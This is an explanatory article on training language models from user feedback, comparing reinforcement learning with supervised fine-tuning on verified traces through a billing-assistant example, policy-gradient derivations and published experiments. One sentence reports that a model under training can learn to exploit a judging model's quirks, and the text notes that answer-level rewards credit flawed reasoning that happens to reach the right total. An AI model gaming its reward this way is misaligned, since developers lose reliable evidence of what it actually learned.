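# Updating language models from user feedback: reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on verified traces

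## From a user's verdict to a change in the model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine the probability of each possible next token. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then adapt it to the work people want from it, which is called post-training. Some of the material for post-training can come from the model's own attempts at tasks. A person or a program judges the result of an attempt, and the developer changes the weights so that the next attempt is more likely to succeed.

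Developers have two standard ways to make that change, and both can start from the same judgments. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they choose texts the model should have written and raise the probability of each token in them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes new attempts, each gets a score, and training shifts probability toward those that scored well.

### A trace and the verdicts on it

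For example, an assistant might answer billing questions for a phone company. A customer moved from a $60 plan to a $40 plan halfway through the month, has a $10 credit, and asks what this month's bill should be. The assistant works in five steps. It looks up the account, charges half a month of the old plan ($30), charges half a month of the new plan ($20), applies the credit, and reports the total. At step 4 it adds the $10 instead of subtracting it, so it reports $60. The customer replies that the total is wrong, and the company's billing system, which has the correct total of $40, confirms the complaint.

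A trace is everything the assistant wrote while working on the task, including its reasoning, its account lookup and its final answer. A verdict is a judgment that a trace succeeded or failed. The customer's verdict is only that the final answer, $60, is wrong, and the mistake could be in any step. A step-level verdict would be that steps 1 to 3 are correct and step 4 is wrong. Researchers call training on final-answer verdicts outcome supervision and training on step-level verdicts process supervision.

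Labelling steps requires a rule for what counts as wrong. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to mark the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a false statement or a step that one would have to undo to reach the right answer. They counted every step before it as correct and every step from it onward as incorrect. Under that rule, step 5 of the billing trace is also wrong, even though the assistant faithfully reported the result of step 4. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, stopped labelling at the first mistake. They point out that step-level verdicts give the same information as a verdict on the whole solution when the solution is fully correct, but also locate the error when it is wrong.

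An answer-level verdict can also miss an error. Suppose another trace leaves out the old plan and the credit and charges the new plan's $40 for the whole month, reaching the right total by the wrong working. Uesato and colleagues measured how often this happens on grade-school word problems by comparing a model trained on its own solutions, filtered only by final answer, with one trained on solutions that people had written. The two got nearly the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among the solutions with right answers, human raters found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. The raters disagreed a lot (the first figure is 7.9% if both raters must object and 31.7% if one objection is enough), so the size of the gap is uncertain.

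Step-level verdicts would catch the $40 shortcut, but they are expensive to collect. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A scoring model trained on those labels was better at picking correct solutions out of a large pool than one trained on final answers. They did not update the model that wrote the solutions, so their result does not show how much step labels help with that. For assistants that act in the world, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action, such as looking up an account twice, was correct until the outcome is known. Developers can train a model to judge steps instead of paying people, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model under training can learn to exploit such a judge's quirks. A customer can give an answer-level verdict without reading the working.

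### Confirming the verdict

Customers make mistakes, and this one might have forgotten the date of the plan change. A developer wants some reason to believe a complaint or a thank-you before training on it.

The easiest way to confirm a user's verdict is with a test. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, describes two standard kinds. For mathematics, a program extracts the final number and compares it with the known answer. For code, the test runs the model's program on inputs with known outputs and gives a reward of 1 if every output matches. The billing company could write a short script that computes the correct total from the plan prices and dates.

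When the assistant's job is to change records in a database, checking those records can show what it did, regardless of what it told the customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer-service jobs for a shop, an airline and a phone company, and much of the grading depends on the state of the records at the end. In the phone-company jobs, for instance, a function checks whether the customer's service is now connected. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) gives the example of a retail order whose status must read "refunded".

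When no program can decide whether an answer is correct, the fallback is a second reader, either a person or a model. Uesato and colleagues had two people label a fifth of the solutions they used for training. They then dropped ambiguous problems and annotators who disagreed too often with the others, which removed about 20% of the data. A model is cheaper than a human reader but judges one kind of case poorly. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had a model revise them, once with simulated user feedback and once without. In the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, a judging model preferred the fixed version just 54.6% of the time when the stronger of their two revising models had written both. So when a judging model finds no fault with an answer, that is weak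 evidence against a user who complained about it.

Sometimes the only check is the user's judgment, which is limited to what the user can see. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted during the day. In one test, the judge read the reactions of simulated customers who could see the conversation but not the company's database. It read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had said thank you. The billing customer is better placed to judge the total, but can't see whether the assistant recorded the credit properly.

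From the complaint alone, the developer learns only that $60 was wrong, so a new trace ending in $50 would need a new complaint. Once the developer knows that the answer is $40, a program can grade any number of new traces. Whatever grades traces this way, whether an answer key, a test suite, a judging model or a person, is a verifier, and a trace it has accepted is a verified trace. Because a verifier can be wrong, even the $40 shortcut would count as a verified trace.

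### Two formulas

Both methods treat the model as a policy, that is, a probability distribution over all the traces it might write for a given prompt. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe SFT as training that makes a loss as small as possible. For $N$ stored pairs of a prompt and a target trace, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

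Here $x_i$ is the prompt of pair number $i$, $y_i$ is its target trace, and $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ writes that trace given the prompt. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the model was certain to write the target, and adds more the less likely the target was. Dividing the sum by $N$ gives the average over all the pairs. Because the model writes one token at a time, the logarithm for the whole trace is a sum over its tokens (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Native Reasoning Models*). The loss therefore includes every token of the target, those in the account lookup as well as those in the total. The formula doesn't include the user's verdict, which the developer used earlier to decide which pairs to store.

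For RL, Jiang and colleagues give

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

In the billing case, the reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the trace $y$ ends in $40 and 0 otherwise. The stored collection $\mathcal{D}$ now supplies only prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those prompts and the traces the model writes for them. Those traces change as training changes the model's weights. The model has no target text to imitate, and any reasoning that ends in $40 earns the same reward, including the shortcut.

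SFT, like RL, can train a model on its own output. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the version of SFT that matters most here, the developer samples traces from the model, keeps those the verifier accepts, and runs SFT on them. Jiang and colleagues, like much of the literature, leave out this version when they say that SFT learns from expert examples and RL from the model's own output.

### The billing case in both pipelines

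Say the developer gives the billing question back to the model and samples 16 traces. Four end in $40 and twelve do not.

| | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from the customer's session | The question and the correct total | The question and the correct total |
| Sampled again | 16 traces, once per round of training | 16 traces, then fresh ones from the changed model, throughout training |
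| Stored as training text | The 4 accepted traces | Nothing for long |
| Discarded | The 12 failed traces, before training | All 16 traces, after they have contributed to an update |
| Updated | The weights, toward every token of the 4 accepted traces | The weights, toward the 4 accepted traces and, in the common methods, away from the 12 failed ones |

The last row on the RL side describes methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each trace against the others for the same prompt. A trace sampled during RL training is called a rollout.

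Neither pipeline, in its plain form, trains on the trace the customer complained about. Supervised fine-tuning can't use it as a target because its answer, $60, is wrong, and RL replaces it with new rollouts. The developer keeps the question the model got wrong and a way to grade further attempts at it. A developer can also train on the $60 trace directly, pushing its probability down. Once the model has changed, that trace is off-policy data, meaning text the current model didn't generate, unlike fresh rollouts, which are on-policy.

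The two pipelines also differ in how often they sample new traces. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the best-known example of RL with a verifier, DeepSeek-AI (2025) generated 8,192 traces at a time, 16 for each question, made 16 updates with them, and then sampled again, for a total of about 5.3 million traces over 10,400 updates. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can stop after one round.

If all 16 traces fail, neither pipeline can improve the model, because SFT has no correct trace to imitate and RL has no contrast between good and bad attempts. If all 16 succeed, SFT still has 16 targets, but an RL method that compares rollouts with one another again has no contrast to learn from. The RLHF Book reports that many developers therefore restrict RL to problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

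### Whose text the model learns from

When the model never gets the bill right by itself, the developer can still run SFT on text from somewhere else.

One option is to correct the trace, for example by having a person rewrite steps 4 and 5. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a less laborious method called rationalization, which gives the model the right answer as a hint, prompts it for reasoning that leads to that answer, and stores the reasoning as if there had been no hint. This produces training text from problems the model had failed. However, if the hint is that the bill must come to $40, the model may well justify it with the new plan's $40 price and check nothing else.

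The user's own words can also serve as the hint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues distinguish feedback by whether the user only says the answer is wrong, names the problem, or supplies the fix. In their planted-error test, a small model repaired 42.7% of the answers without feedback and 77.9% with it. But not every correction belongs in a model that serves everybody. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan has corrected the answer for one person. When the researchers had a model sort real feedback, it classified 47.9% as applying to all future users with the same question. The correction that credits reduce a bill clearly applies to all such users.

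The other option is to use a trace from a stronger model. DeepSeek-AI used traces from its large reasoning model to train several smaller models, a practice known as distillation. The smaller model learns from worked solutions that it might never have produced itself. These traces are off-policy from the start because a different model generated them.

"SFT" can mean training on the model's own accepted traces, on corrected versions of them, or on traces from a stronger model. An experiment that compares SFT on a stronger model's text with RL on the model's own rollouts changes both the training rule and the source of the text, so if RL does better, either change could be the reason.

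### How the two recipes spread

Training a model on its own successes grew out of reinforcement learning (RL), and the distinction between the two methods has been blurred from the beginning. In expert iteration, a method from the 2010s, a program searches for good moves or solutions, learns to imitate what it found, and searches again from its improved state. Zelikman and colleagues applied the idea to written reasoning in 2022. They started with a language model of 6 billion parameters and about ten worked examples, had it reason through thousands of questions, fine-tuned it on the traces that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. On a test of everyday knowledge it scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model 30 times larger trained to answer without reasoning. They also showed that their loop approximates an RL update in which failed traces get zero reward and so drop out. Later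 that year, Uesato and colleagues called the same filtering "Final-Answer RL".

The other recipe got its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier RL for language models had relied on a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. Tulu 3 replaced it with a checking function. OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, made the approach famous. DeepSeek-AI trained a first version, R1-Zero, with no SFT beforehand, rewarding correct final answers and correct formatting without constraining the reasoning itself. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Other developers followed quickly. The RLHF Book lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025 alone, most of which describe some form of RL.

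R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, however. The released R1, which made RL popular, combined RL with large-scale fine-tuning on verified traces. Its developers began with SFT on a few thousand examples, ran RL, and then ran SFT again on traces selected by rejection sampling, mixed with other material. This second round of SFT used about 800,000 samples in all, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A final stage of RL followed.

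The phone company's choice depends on three questions. The first is how many confirmed complaints and sampled traces each method needs before the model gets bills right. A company with a few hundred complaints has far less data than 5.3 million graded traces, although a good verifier lets it sample each question many times. The second is whether the gains last through repeated updates, or the model loses other skills and starts writing the same few things. The third is how each method handles errors in reasoning. SFT makes every token of its target more likely, including any bad step inside an accepted trace. RL can make a failed trace less likely, but with only an answer-level verdict it makes the three sound steps of the $60 trace less likely along with the bad one. It also rewards the $40 shortcut, which SFT would copy.

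## What the mathematics says about the two updates

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. Each step follows a gradient, written $\nabla$, which gives, for each weight, how fast some quantity rises as that weight increases. SFT follows the gradient of the log-probability of its target traces, and RL follows the gradient of the expected reward. If the targets are successful traces the current model has just written, the two gradients point in the same direction.

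### Deriving the policy gradient

For one prompt $x$, the expected reward is a sum over every trace the model might write:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

A change in the weights alters the probabilities and leaves the rewards alone, so the gradient of $J$ is the sum of $r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over all traces. Nobody can add up all possible traces. A developer can sample some, though, provided the sum takes the form of an average over what the model writes. The rule for differentiating a logarithm supplies that form. It gives $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, hence $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and substituting this yields

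$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, the developer samples traces, multiplies each one's $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ by its reward, and averages the results. Ronald Williams published the method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

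With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, failed traces contribute nothing to the policy gradient, and each successful trace contributes the same gradient it would as an SFT target. Of the 16 billing traces, 4 reach the right total, so both methods add up the same four gradients. The policy gradient divides the sum by 16 and SFT divides it by 4, so SFT takes a step four times as long in the same direction, and a smaller learning rate cancels the difference. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, conclude that most RL for language models looks like supervised learning in which the model being trained writes the outputs.

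The two updates match exactly only for the first step after sampling, because after that the traces come from a slightly older version of the model. In practice, the methods also differ in how they handle failures, what they subtract from the reward, how long they reuse a trace, and how they weight easy prompts relative to hard ones.

### Four rollouts, with and without the failures

Most RL methods subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. The result, $r-b$, is called the advantage, which is positive for traces that did better than the baseline and negative for those that did worse. On fresh traces, subtracting the same $b$ from every reward doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities of all traces sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=0$. The subtraction does reduce noise in the gradient estimate. Lowering the probability of failures gives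 a better estimate, from a few rollouts, of the direction that successes alone would give over many.

GRPO uses the average reward of the group as its baseline and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares this with RAFT, a version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that repeats the sampling in every round. The paper uses four rollouts per prompt. If one of the four succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. The success gets $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$.

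| Successes among four | RAFT, each success | GRPO, each success | GRPO, each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to train on | none to train on | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | no failures |

GRPO gives the most weight to whichever result is unusual for that prompt. A rare success gets three times the weight of a common one, and a lone failure gets three times the weight of a common failure. That lone failure has a weight of −1.73 even if it was a good trace that the verifier wrongly rejected. RAFT gives every success the same weight, including the fourth success on a prompt the model has already mastered.

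The weights also affect whether an answer-level verdict punishes good steps along with bad ones. Suppose all four billing rollouts look up the account and charge both plans in identical words, then differ over the credit. GRPO's weights within a group add up to zero, so the shared opening receives a total weight of $1.73-3\times0.58\approx0$, leaving aside any adjustment for length. The update therefore acts only on the text after the rollouts diverge. RAFT raises the probability of the opening along with the rest of the accepted trace. When the rollouts word their good steps differently, as they usually do, GRPO's weights on those steps cancel only on average over many rollouts.

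Grading whole traces can still favor a good step, because the step appears more often in the traces that succeed. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* that a step is more common among rewarded rollouts than among all rollouts if the model sometimes takes it and taking it makes success more likely. For example, if the assistant subtracts the credit in 30% of its rollouts, and succeeds in 80% of those but only 5% of the others, then 27.5% of all rollouts succeed and 87% of the successes contain the subtraction. Kong and colleagues present this as something RL adds to SFT on a fixed set of solutions, which may show only one way to work each problem. But the same result applies to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains on the same rewarded rollouts.

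Training on failures can do harm when nothing offsets them. If failures earn −1 and there is no baseline, an update on a prompt whose four rollouts all fail makes those four traces less likely without raising any alternative. Xiong and colleagues found RAFT nearly as accurate as GRPO. When they removed parts of these methods one at a time, they got the largest improvement over plain REINFORCE by dropping prompts on which every rollout had failed. GRPO ignores such prompts automatically.

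### Reusing old traces

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers take several steps on each batch of traces. The model changes with each step, and to correct for this they multiply each trace's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. A trace that is now twice as likely counts double. Over thousands of tokens, these ratios can become very large or close to zero, so common RL methods compute the ratio for each token and clip it, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than, say, 20% in one batch. Xiong and colleagues added both the ratio and clipping to RAFT and called the result RAFT++, so the correction for old data isn't specific to RL.

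Plain SFT on old successes makes no such correction, but *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that it still raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Let $u$ be the ratio of a trace's current probability to its old one. The current model's expected reward equals the average of $u\,r$ over the old traces, and $u$ is never smaller than $1+\log u$. Replacing $u$ with $1+\log u$ gives the lower bound, which is the SFT objective plus a constant. The bound is exact at $u=1$, where the model hasn't moved, but $1+\log u$ is only 1.69 at $u=2$ and 2.61 at $u=5$. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also notes that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the source of its data. Drawing a new batch of traces from the current model makes the bound exact again.

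Training on old failures is more dangerous than training on old successes. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out that the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A training rule that lowers the probability of a stored failure can therefore keep improving its score by lowering it further, which damages the model. Fresh sampling prevents this because the model almost never produces a trace again once it has become very unlikely. Training only on successes also prevents it, but discards the failures and keeps the model close to the policy that generated the data.

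Their remedy gives successes full weight and reduces the weight of each failure as its probability falls. Once the billing assistant is only a tenth as likely to write the trace that ended in $60, that trace counts a tenth as much. They also show that the baseline doesn't change the average update on fresh traces but does change it on old ones. A positive baseline pushes the model away from everything the old model wrote, and a negative one pulls it back toward what the old model wrote.

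### Easy and hard prompts

Pooling the accepted traces from all prompts lets easy prompts dominate, as in the plain policy gradient, because a prompt with 12 successes supplies 12 times as many targets as a prompt with one. Averaging the successes within each prompt first, or keeping the same number from each, changes the objective to the logarithm of the success rate. If $p$ is the model's success rate on a prompt, the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over successful traces alone equals $\nabla p/p=\nabla\log p$. A rise from 1% to 2% then counts as much as a rise from 50% to 100%.

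Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much each method multiplies a small gain in the success rate:

| Success rate | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | Average over successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

GRPO weights each prompt by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so prompts the model almost always solves get as much weight as those it almost never solves. The weight of 100 in the last column assumes unlimited sampling. With 16 rollouts, a prompt with a 1% success rate yields no successes 85% of the time, and the average weight drops to about 15.

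Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these scales to the plain success rate. All of them have the same optimum, a model that is always right, and differ only in how training reaches it. Tajwar and colleagues reply with evidence that this difference matters. On an image-classification task where they could also compute the exact likelihood, REINFORCE made almost no progress from a low starting point, while averaging over successes came close to exact likelihood training with enough samples.

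They then trained a 360-million-parameter model on a fixed set of grade-school word problems for up to 50 passes. GRPO peaked after about 10 passes, and their method overtook it at around 30 and went on to score higher. A company with a few hundred confirmed complaints would similarly train on the same prompts many times. Their method differs from plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning because it also subtracts a baseline, but both can use the change of scale.

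### Text the model did not write

When the target comes from a person or a stronger model, the equality between SFT and the policy gradient breaks down. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, show how by rewriting the SFT gradient for a target $y^*$ as an average over the model's own traces:

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

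The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 if the model reproduces the target exactly and 0 otherwise. The SFT update can be read as a policy gradient with an implicit reward of $1/\pi_\theta$ for the target and zero for every other trace, even a correct one. If the model would write the target one time in a million, the reward is a million. Wu and colleagues blame this reward for unstable training and for SFT's weak performance on new problems.

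The size of that number is partly an artefact of the rewriting. The model would receive the reward of a million only once in a million attempts, so on average the target always gets a weight of 1. By contrast, RL with a reward of 1 would give it a weight of one millionth. SFT therefore gives text the model would almost never produce the same weight as text it produces often. This problem doesn't arise with the model's own accepted traces, because unlikely traces seldom get into the training set.

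Wu and colleagues' correction, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token, and treats this multiplier as a constant when taking the gradient. Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, training then follows the gradient of each target token's probability instead of the gradient of its log probability. They apply the correction to each token separately because the probability of a whole trace is too small to compute with reliably.

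DFT was compared with ordinary SFT on five models, using 100,000 worked mathematics solutions as training data. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 15.9% on five tests before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. On the 2024 AIME, SFT lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter version from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%. DFT's advantage was much smaller for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that could solve almost nothing before training, which scored 3.2% after SFT and 4.7% after DFT.

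User corrections are a harder case for DFT. Suppose the correction is the word "subtract" at step 4, and the billing assistant gives it a probability of 0.02. DFT multiplies the loss on that word by 0.02, while words the assistant would have written anyway keep nearly their full weight. Worked solutions to problems a model can already partly solve don't test this weakness.

### How much a verdict tells the model

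A trace that the model wrote itself contains nothing new to it, apart from anything it looked up along the way. Only the verdict is new. Information theory measures news in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a verdict carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At a success rate of 0.5 that is 1 bit. At 0.01 it is about 0.08 bits, because nearly every verdict is the failure one would have predicted. The rare success is worth 6.6 bits, but it comes once in a hundred attempts. The common practice of keeping problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time guarantees at least 0.72 bits per verdict.

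Text from outside the model carries far more information than a verdict of "right" or "wrong". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates roughly 3 bits per token for the text that trained GPT-4. At that rate, a corrected billing trace of 200 tokens would hold about 600 bits, although many of them would concern wording rather than billing. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* uses a cleaner example, in which a model has to memorise a number between 1 and $N$. The model needs to see the number only once, but if it is told only "right" or "wrong", the number of attempts it needs grows in proportion to $N$. If a bill has 100 possible whole-dollar totals, a customer who names the correct one supplies 6.6 bits, while a developer who had only complaints would need about 50 guesses to find it.

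People often use such counts to argue that SFT is more efficient than RL. The intuition, as set out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), is that SFT computes a loss on every token, while RL gets a single number at the end of a rollout that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. This argument holds for SFT on someone else's text but not for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. That method also computes a loss on every token, but the only information it has about those tokens is that the trace passed, and discarding the failed traces can only lower the total information.

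### One user, one trace, one verdict

GRPO can't use the customer's complaint directly. In a group of one, the mean reward equals the single reward, so the advantage is zero whether the customer complained or said thank you. The most direct workaround is to replay the task and grade the new rollouts with the billing script, provided the company can restore the account to its original state.

Another way is to keep a running baseline. Xu and Ding (2025) store an estimate of the success rate for each prompt in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*. They take one rollout at a time and use the reward minus the estimate as the advantage. If the estimate is 0.9, a failure gets −0.9 and a success gets +0.1, before they rescale the advantages across the whole batch. The estimate comes from running counts of successes and failures. Before adding a new result, they shrink both counts, and they shrink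 them more if the model has changed more since its last rollout on that prompt. If the counts are 9 and 1 and shrink by 20%, a new failure changes them to 7.2 and 1.8, and the estimate drops from 0.9 to 0.8.

On five hard mathematics tests, the method scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than GRPO. *SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to long traces with tool use, where advantages that balance across traces can still be unbalanced across tokens because some traces are much longer than others. Both versions rely on seeing the same prompts again, and Xu and Ding start each prompt's estimate from several rollouts. Most customers ask their question once, so a company would have to estimate a success rate for a type of question, such as questions about bills with a mid-month plan change.

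Other losses take stored verdicts directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a better trace $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ for the same prompt:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds. $y^-$ is the trace the user complained about, and $y^+$ can be a corrected trace or a successful replay. Le Roux and colleagues warn that because the loss depends only on the gap between the two, it can improve while the good trace becomes less likely, as long as the bad trace's probability falls faster.

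Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single traces marked good or bad instead of pairs, so it fits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data better than GRPO or DPO does. It compares each trace's change in probability with a reference level that it estimates from other traces. If the customer explained the mistake, the developer can also train on the explanation.

### When RL should beat maximum likelihood

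A script's verdicts on replayed bills all follow from the plan prices and dates the company already had, so sampling more rollouts adds no information about the bill. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from a more general puzzle about training on data in which people preferred one answer to another. The offline route fits the policy directly to those preferences by maximum likelihood, meaning it looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The online route fits a reward model to the same data, then trains the policy against it on fresh samples. Fitting a reward model first can only lose information, yet the online route usually gives better models.

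Under ideal conditions, the two routes provably lead to the same policy. RL with a bonus for varied output ends in a policy that gives each trace a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. A policy and a reward model are then two descriptions of the same preferences, and the best fit to the data is the same in either description. The proof assumes that the policy and reward networks can express exactly the same set of preferences, that training finds the optimum at each stage, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards.

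Experiments by Swamy and colleagues contradicted the prediction. They trained small models to summarise posts, using the same data, starting model and loss (DPO) for the offline and online routes. For the online route, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that, at 1.4 billion parameters, the offline model won 49.7% of the comparisons, or 52.2% after a second pass over the data, and the online model won 56.1%. A further online round on top of the offline model reached 59.3% without any new human judgments.

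Their explanation is that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a few thousand preferences may be enough to learn a good verifier but far too few to learn a good policy. RL then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple verifier, while offline training searches all policies. Supporting this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

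If they are right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as writing. One test used two-word summaries, and an online round raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The other scored summaries by word overlap with a hidden reference text, so a perfect verifier would have to contain the reference and could simply output it. The online round changed that score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second offline pass reached 0.358. They also tested rival explanations. For instance, nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online round barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make the optimization easier. Theirs is the explanation that survived the tests, but it isn't proven, and the evidence comes from one task, small models and one automatic judge.

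Swamy and colleagues note that the argument also applies to reward models learned from right-or-wrong labels. For the phone company, it supports sampling and checking new traces rather than SFT on a fixed store of text. It gives no reason to prefer GRPO to repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which uses the same verifier on the same kind of fresh traces. It also implies that the advantage shrinks as data accumulate, since enough examples would determine the right behaviour everywhere. In the summarisation task, however, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points across all the dataset sizes they tried. When only a few hundred human judgments are available, they advise using them to learn a verifier, but a company that can already compute the correct bill has a verifier without needing any judgments.

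## Experiments that give both methods the same problems

A company whose script can compute every correct bill still has to choose a training method. In theory, the choice should matter little as long as the model trains on fresh traces of its own. Published results differ on how much it matters in practice, and some point to opposite conclusions about which method is better. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers held different things equal. Two training runs can use the same problems but differ in how many traces the model samples, how many of those it trains on, how much compute they use, and who wrote the training text.

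### The same rollouts, with and without failures

Xiong and colleagues kept the most conditions equal between the methods. They gave RAFT and GRPO the same number of rollouts and the same mathematics problems, drawn from a collection of about 860,000 with known answers. In each round, they took 1,024 problems and sampled four traces for each. They tuned each method's settings separately, then averaged accuracy over three mathematics tests.

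| Method | Trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Successes | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Successes | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Successes and failures | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Successes and failures | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Successes and failures | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE without one-sided problems | Successes and failures | 56.4% | 28.5% |

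PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older RL method that trains a second network to predict rewards and uses the predictions as its baseline. The last row excludes every problem on which all four rollouts succeeded or all four failed.

On the Qwen model, plain RAFT scored 4.0 points below GRPO. RAFT++, which adds only the correction for old traces, closed 3.8 points of that gap. Most of RL's apparent advantage over plain RAFT therefore came from the correction, which a developer can use with either method. The correction's two parts, a probability ratio and clipping, have to be used together, since the ratio without clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

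Failures were mildly useful as long as the model had also solved the same problem. On the Llama model, REINFORCE finished with a lower score than RAFT, but it scored slightly higher than GRPO once Xiong and colleagues removed the one-sided problems.

RAFT++ also improved faster than GRPO at the start. Its progress slowed after about 100 rounds, or some 410,000 rollouts, and GRPO later overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of the RAFT++ model, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell much more steeply than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues think the model had stopped producing different approaches and so had less to learn from. When they let token probabilities rise by up to 28% per batch instead of 20%, entropy stayed steadier and RAFT++ performed better late in training, which supports their explanation. A company that can afford only a short run might never reach the point where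 GRPO overtakes RAFT++.

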